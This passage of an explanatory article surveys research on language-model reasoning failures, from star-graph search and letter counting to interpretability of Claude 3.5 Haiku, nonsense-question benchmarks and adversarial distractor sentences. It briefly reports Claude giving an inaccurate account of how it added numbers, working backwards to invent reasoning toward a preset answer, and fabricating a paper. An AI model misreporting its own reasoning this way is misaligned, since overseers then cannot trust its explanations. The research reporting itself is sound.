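| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

These scores are generous because a model got credit for a length if it did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches. GPT-5.4's limit might rise with extra training, which OpenAI doesn't offer for that model.

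Yet a lack of layers can't fully explain these limits. Models trained only on shorter branches still did better than chance at up to eight nodes, although training directly on branches of six or more had taught them nothing. They could carry out the longer search but couldn't discover it from examples that gave only the answer. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write the backward path first, the models learned to handle 20 nodes, the most the team tried, after just 20 weight updates.

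Limited computation per token is therefore a plausible cause of the failures in earlier sections where the answer depends on several steps that the model doesn't write out. It isn't a good explanation for failures on edited riddles that take only one step to solve.

### Matching steps from the training data

Even when a model writes out its steps, it may be repeating pieces of calculations it has seen instead of applying a general rule. Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested this in *Faith and Fate* (2023) with multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. They drew each calculation as a graph of small operations. For example, to work out 47 × 36, you multiply 7 by 6, write the 2 and carry the 4, then multiply 4 by 6 and add the carried 4 to get 28, which you write before the 2 to make 282. You multiply 47 by 30 in the same way to get 1,410, then add the two results to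 get 1,692.

Dziri's team gave GPT-3 extra training on problems up to a certain size. It became very good at problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones, even though they use the same small operations. Parts of the calculation were more likely to have appeared in full in the training data when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. The team concluded that models solve such problems largely by matching familiar pieces of calculation, without a reliable way of putting them together.

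This resembles the failures on famous riddles, but at the level of single steps. A model that has often seen 47 × 6 but never 282 + 1,410 may get the product right and the sum wrong. But the correlation could have another cause, because short, simple pieces are more likely both to appear in the data and to be solved correctly. Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors grow exponentially with the size of the problem, a claim that depends on the same kind of assumptions as LeCun's formula.

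Multiplication is difficult for a model that has to answer immediately, because it must keep partial results until it needs them. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* identifies this as a main difficulty for standard training. Models may also learn arithmetic in a different order from people. In the experiments in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learning addition mastered the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. People start with the units because they need to carry, but the leading digit is easier to guess approximately. If two numbers of the same length start with 3 and 5, their sum starts with 8 or 9. The models probably learned first whatever reduced the loss most quickly.

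### A model that solves only the hard boards

We can rule out some of these causes in Bhatia's 15-puzzle model. It learned from a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards and then solved nearly every new scrambled board, but it failed on boards that were already solved or one move away.

Memorised answers can't explain the model's successes, because the puzzle has $16!/2$, or about 10.5 trillion, solvable arrangements, and the training data covered roughly one in ten million of them. On 2,996 of the test boards, the model made exactly the moves the teaching program would have made, and it solved two more by a different route. One of its solutions took 88 moves. The text contains only the starting board and a list of moved tiles, so the model must have somehow kept track of where the tiles were.

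Accumulated errors don't explain the failures either, because the model went wrong within a few moves of the start. Too little computation is also unconvincing as a cause, because the model only has to write a full stop when the board is already in order.

The gap in the training data explains much more. The chance that a million random boards include the solved one is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}461{,}394{,}944{,}000} \approx 0.0000001$$

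or about one in ten million. So in practically every training sentence, the token after the starting board was a move. A model that never considers stopping there gets the same training loss as one that checks whether the board is in order.

Bhatia notes that this is the reverse of how people fail, since they usually manage the easy boards first.

A different training objective wouldn't necessarily have helped. A network trained on the same million boards to produce a complete solution in one go would also have had no examples of solved boards. Next-token prediction imitated its source faithfully wherever there was data. The model failed because it learned by imitation from examples that had a gap, and many other methods share that weakness.

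### Prediction that requires more than copying

The case for next-token prediction starts from the fact that some text is very hard to predict without working out what produced it. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The team trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules.

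The model named legal moves almost every time, even when Li's team left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four opening moves, a quarter of the possible games. The team then trained a separate small program to read the state of the board from the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a game. This worked well, so the activations contained that information. To find out whether the model used it, the team altered the activations so that a disc changed colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

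This is strong evidence against the idea that next-token predictors can only copy sequences they have seen. Othello also differs from the star graph in that every game begins with positions that are easy to track, and each move adds only one more change. This probably matters because it means the training data contains easy problems that lead up to harder ones, much like the mixed graphs that made the star task learnable. The same is true of Bhatia's sentences, where the model has to track the board after one move, then two, and so on.

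A model can track a board without playing well, however. The games that Li's team generated consisted of random legal moves, so predicting them required the rules but no strategy. Next-token training favors learning whatever helps predict the training text, including the habits of whoever wrote it.

Eran Malach proved a more general result on the same side in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023). He showed that even very simple next-token predictors can learn any procedure that a computer can carry out efficiently, as long as the training text includes the intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to say whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so a partly correct method gets no credit, as with the first step on a star graph. But if the text gives a running answer after each digit, the model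 only needs to learn when to flip the previous answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan see no conflict between this and their own result. Their training examples don't include the backward path before the first node, and when researchers add it, the task becomes easy.

Malach's condition matters a great deal for everyday questions, because people leave out steps that seem too obvious to write. For example, people who tell a friend to drive to the car wash rarely add that the car has to be there. Reinforcement learning may fill some of these gaps, since the model then has to write its own steps, but Malach's theorem doesn't cover a model that has to find the steps itself.

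### From small models to large ones

A single small model can refute a claim about what language models must do or can't do. Bhatia's experiment shows that a model that solves hard cases may not solve easy ones. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that predicting text can't produce anything beyond copying. We can't infer from either model how often a commercial assistant will fail, or which of the possible causes is responsible when it does.

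An assistant is also trained on text about rules, finished jobs and trick questions, and it may apply some of that to a case its training data left out. Bhatia's model was not trained on any such text.

The comparison by Xu and colleagues is more useful here because it tests both kinds of model on the same task. Greater size helped a lot when graphs had more branches. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten branches, even short ones, while Qwen2.5-7B, which has several thousand times as many weights, solved them perfectly. But on longer branches, Qwen did no better than the small model. Larger models also went through the same two stages in training. They first guessed among the start's neighbours, then either learned the full method suddenly or never learned it. So at least one weakness of small models shrinks only slowly with size. This weakness applies when the model can't write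 out its steps, which most current assistants can do.

Even this may have little bearing on ordinary language. Frydenlund warns against using star graphs as a stand-in for other kinds of search, partly because their nodes have no meaning. The words in a question about a car wash carry a lot of information about which things usually go together. These associations often help a model find the answer without a search, but they sometimes lead it to the wrong one.

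## What measurements inside models show

A model's answer alone rarely shows how the model reached it. If a model says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, it may have worked out that the state is Texas, or it may only have learned that "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together. Comparing its answers with and without thinking mode doesn't show which happened. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models also recall many more simple facts when they reason first, so better answers with thinking can come from better recall.

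Researchers separate recall from computation with the same two methods as in the Othello study. They train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact from a model's activations, and they change the activations while the model is running. If replacing the activations for Texas with those for California changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the model was using Texas as an intermediate step, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't need.

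### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

GPT-4o's software splits "strawberry" into three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives a learned list of numbers for each token instead of its letters. It can still learn from dictionaries, spelling lessons and similar text that "berry" contains two r's. To count the r's in "strawberry", it has to retrieve the count for each token (zero, one and two) and add them. A model that detected only whether each token contains an r would answer two, the wrong answer in the viral screenshots, but other errors could also produce that answer.

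Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, tested eight models of that year on 10,000 words. Each model had to count how many times each letter appeared in a word, and any wrong count made the whole word wrong. GPT-4o did best but got 17 percent of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong. The team then checked which properties of a word were related to errors. In the table, 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

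| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are, on average | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last row is the number of letters in the word minus the number of different letters. "Strawberry" has ten letters, eight of them different, so its value is two. Models rarely reported a letter that wasn't in the word and were usually right about letters that occur once. Most errors involved letters that occur two or three times, which models usually undercounted.

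Fu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the letters but can't count them, and that tokenization isn't the main problem. Their best evidence is that models did about equally badly whether both copies of a letter were in one token or split across two. This makes it unlikely that adding across tokens is the only difficulty. But tokenization could still be a cause, because a token doesn't show its spelling, and a model that doesn't know "berry" has two r's will fail even though both are in one token. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) found that models counted more accurately when they wrote out their steps and the tokens didn't merge neighbouring letters in the usual way.

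Spelling the word out deals with both difficulties. Once the model has written s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, each letter is usually a separate token, and the model can go through them one at a time, keeping a running count. It still has to spell the word correctly, but McCoy's group found that models mostly can. Spelling words out probably helps explain why o1, which reasons before it answers, could count letters in whole paragraphs when six other models couldn't.

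This failure therefore has a different cause from giving the famous answer to an edited riddle. Models made more mistakes on an edited riddle when they had memorized the original better, but how common a word is barely affected letter counting. The remedies differ too. Spelling out a word gives the model information that its tokens hide. With an edited riddle, the model already has the full text, and it can still reason at length about the wrong version.

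Expectation may still play some part in letter counting. Most letters occur in a given word once or not at all, and Fu's team suggests that models may favour those counts because they are common. That would explain why the models' counts are too low. It would be the same kind of bias that McCoy and colleagues describe, but towards a common number instead of a familiar text.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

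*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed look inside a commercial assistant. It comes from Anthropic and examines one of the company's own small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Single units in a network usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the model that is easier to interpret. It contains 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced which features affected which others, then altered the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

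In one test, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that Claude did not improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

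The word Claude had planned to end on also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit.

Next-token training can produce this kind of planning because the model uses activations from earlier in the text to predict a word late in a line. When the optimizer reduces the loss on the rhyming word, it also adjusts what the model computes at the line break several tokens earlier, even though the loss is calculated for one token at a time.

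### Adding 36 and 59

Claude also added numbers in an unexpected way. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another set used the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum ends in 5. Claude needed both results to reach the right answer, 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path relies on something like a memorised addition table, but Claude also used that table far outside arithmetic, so a memorised fact can evidently be part of a fairly general method. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and ended at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959, which makes the year 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9,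 the predicted year changed to 1998.

When the team asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and most explanations in Claude's training text presumably describe it, but the team found no sign that Claude had used it. Claude had learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. The reasons that models gave for walking to the car wash may be equally unreliable accounts of what happened inside them.

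Written steps can mislead even when they come before the answer. In another case, Claude had a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. Not all written reasoning is like this, and intermediate steps help with long problems, but a tester can't assume that a model used every step it wrote.

Claude used recall and computation in parallel to answer the Dallas question. Its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "capital" to favour Austin, and swapping in California changed the answer to Sacramento. The Dallas features also had a direct connection to Austin. Both routes lead to the same answer here, so the direct one does no harm. In an edited question, two such routes might lead to different answers, and the model's answer would then depend on which was stronger.

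These results have large limitations, most of which the team states itself. Its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, the method captures a small part of what the model does, and it doesn't explain the attention patterns that move information between tokens. The team found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems, perhaps because the method missed the others or because Claude doesn't always plan. The team fairly calls its examples "existence proofs", since they establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme but not how often it plans anything.

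### A direction between memory and reasoning

Other researchers have looked for a difference between recall and reasoning that holds across many questions. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on questions such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" with activations on questions such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

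$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the question, and $r$ is a direction that points from typical memory questions towards typical reasoning questions. To push a model along it, the team added a multiple of $r$ to the activations as the model worked:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards reasoning, and a negative one pushes it towards memory. The table shows how a positive $\alpha$ affected four pretrained models on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, and on the school math problems in GSM8K.

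| Model | MMLU-Pro reasoning, before → after (% correct) | GSM8K, before → after (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |

The direction clearly affects performance, but the gains are uneven, and "mediated by a single direction" overstates most of them. The labels are also indirect, because they are GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question needs, not records of how a model answered it.

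Hong and colleagues then tested models on GSM-Symbolic, the version of GSM8K with new names and numbers. When they pushed the models away from reasoning, scores fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems, and a slight push raised scores on the originals a little. They take this as a sign that the models had partly memorised GSM8K. The comparison is useful because the team altered each model in the same way for both sets, whereas the drop that Mirzadeh's team found from changing the numbers was open to a statistical objection.

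Pushing a model's activations towards memory, rather than reasoning, can also correct a wrong answer. Asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high, Llama 3 8B used reasoning and answered that the speed would be a quarter of the original. The speed in air doesn't depend on the frequency, and the model answered correctly after a push towards memory. The question was one of 184 that Llama had got wrong and for which its activations were on the unexpected side, such as a memory question with activations typical of reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the expected side corrected 21 percent of the answers. Since all the original answers were wrong, any disturbance to the activations could only have raised the score, and would sometimes have done so through a lucky guess.

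In three of the four model families, the pretrained model and the assistant built from it had very similar patterns along this direction, which suggests that the direction forms in pretraining. But the models were small, and the questions had short answers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, but points out that studying a model at a single stage can't show whether the direction stays the same through further training. This matters for reasoning models because their later training is much longer.

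### Removing what a model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, worked on the weights instead of the activations. The team, at the company Goodfire, asked how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. This is the curvature of the loss. Changing a direction that stores one memorised passage can raise the loss on that passage steeply and leave other text alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction has a curvature of 1 for a single text in 10,000 and 0 for the others, while another has a curvature of 0.01 for all of them. The averages are

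$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.0001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01$$

so the direction that every text uses stands out by a factor of 100, and the memorised passage fades into the background. Merullo's team removed low-curvature parts of the weights in three layers of OLMo 2 7B, whose pretraining text is public, and tested what was left.

| Task | Score kept after the edit (% of original) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
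| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Before the edit, the model continued 99.9 percent of the memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards, it continued 3.4 percent of them, and 16.1 percent of a separate set of famous quotations. The edit impaired the model's recall of rare facts more than of common ones. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent, but it could still name a country's largest city about as well as before.

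The drop in mathematics seems to contradict Hong's team, which counts school problems as reasoning. Both groups tested OLMo 2 7B, so a difference between models can't explain it. An example from the edited model offers a likely explanation. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It kept the plan but made an arithmetic error, much as one would expect if the plan is general and the sums depend on something closer to Claude's addition table.

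Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the damaged parts hold memorised sums or precise machinery for calculation that the model rarely uses on ordinary text, which would also have low average curvature. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it didn't remove only memory.

### Conditions and riddles seen from inside

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, August 2026) examines the brittle failures more directly. It uses questions like the one about the car wash, with and without the hidden constraint. From a model's activations, a probe identified which version the model had received with 94.5 percent accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 percent for GPT-OSS-20B.

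A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so the team also tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They took activations from a version of the question that states the constraint and inserted them at the end of the version that doesn't. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the preference for the right answer by 6.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 600. The same patch moved the answer by only 0.84 nats when the constraint didn't apply, so it wasn't simply carrying over the cautious answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching changed almost nothing (−0.07 nats).

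The paper calls hidden-constraint failure "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem". This is plausible for Qwen3-14B, and it agrees with the earlier finding that models do better once a question states the condition. The case is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper calls it a textbook routing failure, but its own definition requires that patching repair the answer, and patching didn't do so in this model. The probe may have picked up general differences in wording between the two versions, since people find the versions without a constraint less natural.

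None of these teams looked inside a model while it gave the famous answer to an edited riddle. Models' answers show that the edits do affect them to some extent. In Fascendini and colleagues' study, models looked for a trick in 82.7 percent of their answers to real riddles and 49.7 percent of those to edited ones. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025) describes a way to search for the layer at which a memorised misconception gives way to the right answer, by patching in activations from a question that the model reasons through correctly. But that question is something like an unseen school maths problem, which has almost nothing in common with the misconception. Malek's chameleons and football fans would make a much better pair, because the logic is the same and only the familiar wording differs.

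*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies how QwQ-32B solves block-stacking puzzles disguised in unrelated words, on which ordinary assistants score close to zero. It hypothesizes that a reasoning model gradually gives the words new internal meanings as it writes, until it can work with the puzzle's structure. If this is right, it would help explain why some reasoning models are harder to mislead with familiar wording.

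### Is it "just autocomplete"?

Lindsey's team sees its results as evidence against the simplest version of this description. The team writes that, in the poem, Claude is "not simply predicting its own future output" but considering several endings, and that changing which one it prefers changes the line. The rhyme and Dallas experiments refute the description of Claude as "autocomplete" if the word means continuing a text from the last few words, as a phone keyboard does. Experiments on Othello-GPT had already refuted that description for a small model. None of these experiments contradicts the description if "autocomplete" only means that the model produces text token by token and learned to do so largely by prediction.

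Merullo and colleagues instead emphasise the "idiosyncratic, narrowly-used structures" they find behind arithmetic and factual recall. They cite a study by Yaniv Nikankin and others that describes language models as solving maths with "a bag of heuristics". On this view, a model has many narrow mechanisms that together usually produce the right answer, and it fails on questions they don't cover. That would explain how a model can do research mathematics and still miss an easy question.

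The two views are compatible, and Lindsey's own account of addition fits both, since it describes two partial methods that give a correct sum only together. But a model built from narrow mechanisms can still be reliable. People also memorise the addition table, and Claude's entry for 6 + 9 worked in both astronomy and citations. Whether a model fails depends more on how it combines its mechanisms, and on what happens when they give conflicting results, than on how narrow each one is.

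One of Lindsey's cases shows this going wrong. Claude's features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. This works well for questions about Michael Jordan. But when asked for a paper by a particular researcher, Claude made one up, and the team found some evidence that it did so because the name was familiar enough to switch off those features. Recognising a name is a surface cue that usually goes with knowing something about the person, but here it was misleading.

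## Steering models into nonsense

Claude invented a paper because a researcher's name was familiar, so the person asking had caused the mistake by accident. People can also cause such mistakes on purpose, with an absurd question, an irrelevant sentence, a long repetition or a token that was rare in the model's training data. These inputs cause failures in different ways, and only some of the failures come from a bias toward familiar text.

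### Questions that make no sense

Kevin Lacker put nonsense questions to GPT-3 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). OpenAI had not yet turned the model into an assistant, and it only continued text, so Lacker began each session with OpenAI's standard prompt of five factual questions and their answers. GPT-3 then continued in the same style. It answered correctly that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered that a foot has two and the sun has one. When asked "How do you sporgle a morgle?", it replied, "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." It named William Penn, who governed part of what later became the country, as president of the United States in 1700.

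Next-token prediction explains these answers well. Every question in the prompt had a definite answer, given immediately in a full sentence, so another confident answer was the most likely continuation. This model had no post-training for agreeable replies, so that can't be the cause.

If the prompt set the pattern, a different prompt should change the answers. Lacker links to a prompt by Nick Cammarata with which GPT-3 could handle nonsense questions. Willison passed on another in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. It instructs the model to answer "yo be real" if a question is nonsense. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that with this prompt GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, it would also answer "yo be real" to a sensible question about something odd.

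In 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published absurd questions along with GPT-3's answers. According to a comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, ChatGPT apparently gets his examples right, but post-trained models still often produce nonsense. His examples are too few to show whether models had become less prone to nonsense in general.

### Requests that nobody could carry out

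Wu and colleagues developed the car-wash question into SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests that are impossible in less obvious ways. A user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station, buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. In each request, the user gives prices, distances or times, six numbers on average, and asks for a plan or a calculation. The right reply is to point out that the plan can't work, rather than calculate as if it could.

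The team sorted replies by whether and when the model noticed the problem. The table shows how often each model noticed and declined, and how often it noticed early but complied. The published compliance rate leaves out replies in which the model declined, so the last column adds them back.

| Model | Declined (% of requests) | Noticed but complied (% of requests) | Published compliance rate (%) | Complied, of all replies that noticed (%) |
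|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 53.1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 68.2 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 13.2 | 51.2 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2 | 21.1 | 70.1 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 67.7 | 37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 86.2 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 81.8 | 56 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 48.0 | 28 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 63.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 78.2 | 58 |
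| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1 | 27.8 | 66.8 | 52 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 66.4 | 53 |

The figure of 86.2 percent for GLM-5.1 sounds as if the model almost never acted on what it had noticed. But the calculation compares the 44.0 percent of replies that noticed and complied only with another 7.0 percent that noticed after they had started on the numbers. It omits the 27.1 percent that noticed and declined:

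$$\frac{44.0}{44.0 + 7.0} \approx 0.86, \qquad \frac{44.0}{44.0 + 7.0 + 27.1} \approx 0.56$$

So GLM-5.1 went along with a bit more than half of the requests it had recognised as impossible, which is still about three times Claude Opus 4.7's rate. Some of these replies may have given the user a clear warning, because under the marking rule, a reply that identifies the problem early counts as compliance if it then goes on to "lengthy computation or planning".

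These rates don't describe everyday use, because Wu's team had four strong models take turns attempting the draft requests and kept only those that produced a failure. If a model spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. On 207 of the final requests, all twelve models failed, but nobody tested people on them, so we don't know how many a careful reader would miss. Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked first among the models tested, also wrote and judged drafts.

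In all four kinds of request, models failed more often when the request contained more numbers. This fits the idea that a request full of numbers looks like the ordinary calculations that are solved many times in a model's training data. But the team compared different requests rather than adding numbers to the same one, so the requests with more numbers may also have been harder for other reasons.

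### Do the models know better?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but don't use it. To check, they took the cases where a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and retested four of the models with three prompts: a hint that the plan might not be feasible, an explicit statement of the problem, and a question about the underlying fact with no task around it. With the explicit statement and with the question, all four models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. With the hint alone, GLM-5.1 did so 98.8 percent of the time and Kimi K2 92.9 percent.

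This is good evidence about the retested replies, but in those replies the models had already noticed the problem, so it's hardly surprising that they knew about it. The team didn't retest the requests where a model had noticed nothing. Those requests were more common for most of the models, and they are the cases where knowledge might really be missing.

With less contrived questions, models sometimes do seem to miss the problem altogether. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, half of them based on a false assumption. Five models' confidence in their answers scored only 0.49 to 0.58 at separating the two halves, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound didn't help much. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and those with a false assumption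 0.84. A mistaken belief about how something works is harder to spot than a slotted spoon full of water, so this doesn't contradict Wu's result, but it limits how far we can generalise it.

Whether a model accepts a false premise also depends on whether the premise helps it produce an answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compared unsupported statements that helped produce an answer with equally coherent ones that didn't, and found that models adopted only the helpful ones. A model may therefore detect that a necessary number is missing, yet accept a baseless number that fills the gap. A model would behave this way if post-training had taught it to give complete answers, or if it had learned from school exercises, where nearly every number in a question is meant to be used.

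### Can later training fix it?

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, is the closest successor to Lacker's questions. It has 100 questions that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways, and three models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or accepts it. Arena, a platform for comparing language models, reports that models clearly rejected between 2 and 91 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 91 percent, compared with 78 percent for Qwen 3.5, 48 percent for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 13 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

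All of these models were first trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, so that training doesn't inevitably lead a model to accept nonsense. Arena suggests that developers can train models to reject it and that Anthropic has done so. Differences in post-training are the most likely reason for the wide range of results. But the companies also use different pretraining text and model sizes, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of post-training.

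More thinking often lowered the score. Arena attributes this to reasoning training, which rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they spend extra effort building an answer instead of questioning the problem. An independent critique, also called *BullshitBench v2*, compared 25 pairs of settings and found that more reasoning helped in eight, hurt in 11 and made no clear difference in six. It proposes reply length as the cause, since scores tended to fall where reasoning made replies longer, and the marking rules penalise a reply if the answer outweighs the objection.

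The same critique searched the replies that the judges had marked as accepting nonsense, and in 6 percent of them it found explicit signs that the model had noticed the nonsense. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" wasn't a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. A low mark is reasonable because the user still gets a useless scoring system, but the mark doesn't show that the model was fooled. The search looked for particular phrases, so it would have missed a model that noticed without saying so.

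BullshitBench has no sensible questions, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) included answerable questions in its test of a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up answers to 69.1 percent of 110 questions with a false premise, and wrongly declined only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable ones. A Gemma model of comparable size made up answers 43 percentage points less often and a Llama model 56 points less often, which again suggests that the tendency depends heavily on how developers train a model.

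Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether the task was feasible. Without any extra training, both then declined many more of the impossible requests. Requiring a formal verdict before the answer worked less well, perhaps because a model can write "feasible" without checking and then attempt the task anyway. The team didn't test these instructions on possible requests, where they might make a model object needlessly.

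The original GPT-3 shows that pretraining is enough to produce confident answers to nonsense, and post-training seems to largely determine how much of that behavior remains. Post-training may also add a tendency to comply even when the model has recognized that a request is impossible. GLM-5.1, for example, often wrote that a plan couldn't work and then planned it anyway. None of these studies measured how much post-training adds, which would require giving the same impossible requests to a pretrained model and the assistant built from it.

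### Irrelevant sentences

Even a sensible input can mislead a model. Freda Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant context made language models worse at solving problems, and in a later test, adding one statement lowered GPT-4o's score on school arithmetic by about 32 points. Those statements were about the people or objects in the problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked instead for sentences that would mislead models on any mathematics problem.

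They searched on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than a reasoning model. GPT-4o kept rewriting each problem, up to 20 times, until V3 got it wrong. This worked for 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved in their original form, and 114 of those rewrites also misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. When people checked these, they found that only 60 percent still asked the same question as the original. From the rest of the evidence, the team picked out three sentences that it could add to any problem:

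- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The team added each of the three sentences to 225 new problems. R1 answered wrongly 1.5 percent of the time without an added sentence. Its combined error rate, which counts a problem as wrong if R1 failed it with any of the three sentences, was 4.5 percent. A smaller model trained on R1's output had a combined error rate of 8 percent, 2.83 times its own rate without an added sentence.

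The combined figure gives the model three chances to fail. If the 1.5 percent is the error rate for a single attempt, and errors are independent, then three sentences with no effect at all would produce a combined rate of

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percent. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2 percent. Errors are probably not independent, because some problems are harder than others, so chance alone would give somewhat less than this. Still, it could account for much of the reported threefold increase.

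The savings advice alone multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the question about 175 alone doubled it. The sentence about cats, which gave the paper its title, left R1's error rate unchanged and multiplied the smaller model's by 1.24. Yet according to the abstract, this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. An error rate of 1.5 percent is about three problems in 225, so even a doubling involves very few wrong answers.

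The savings advice isn't clearly irrelevant, either. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to earn the money back. Her monthly revenue is $4,000, but with the advice added, the model answered $4,625. That is the right amount if she puts 20 percent of her profit into savings and uses only the rest to recover the cost:

$$\frac{2{,}500}{0.8} + 1{,}500 = 4{,}625$$

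The model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem, as it might have done with the donated loaves in GSM-Symbolic.

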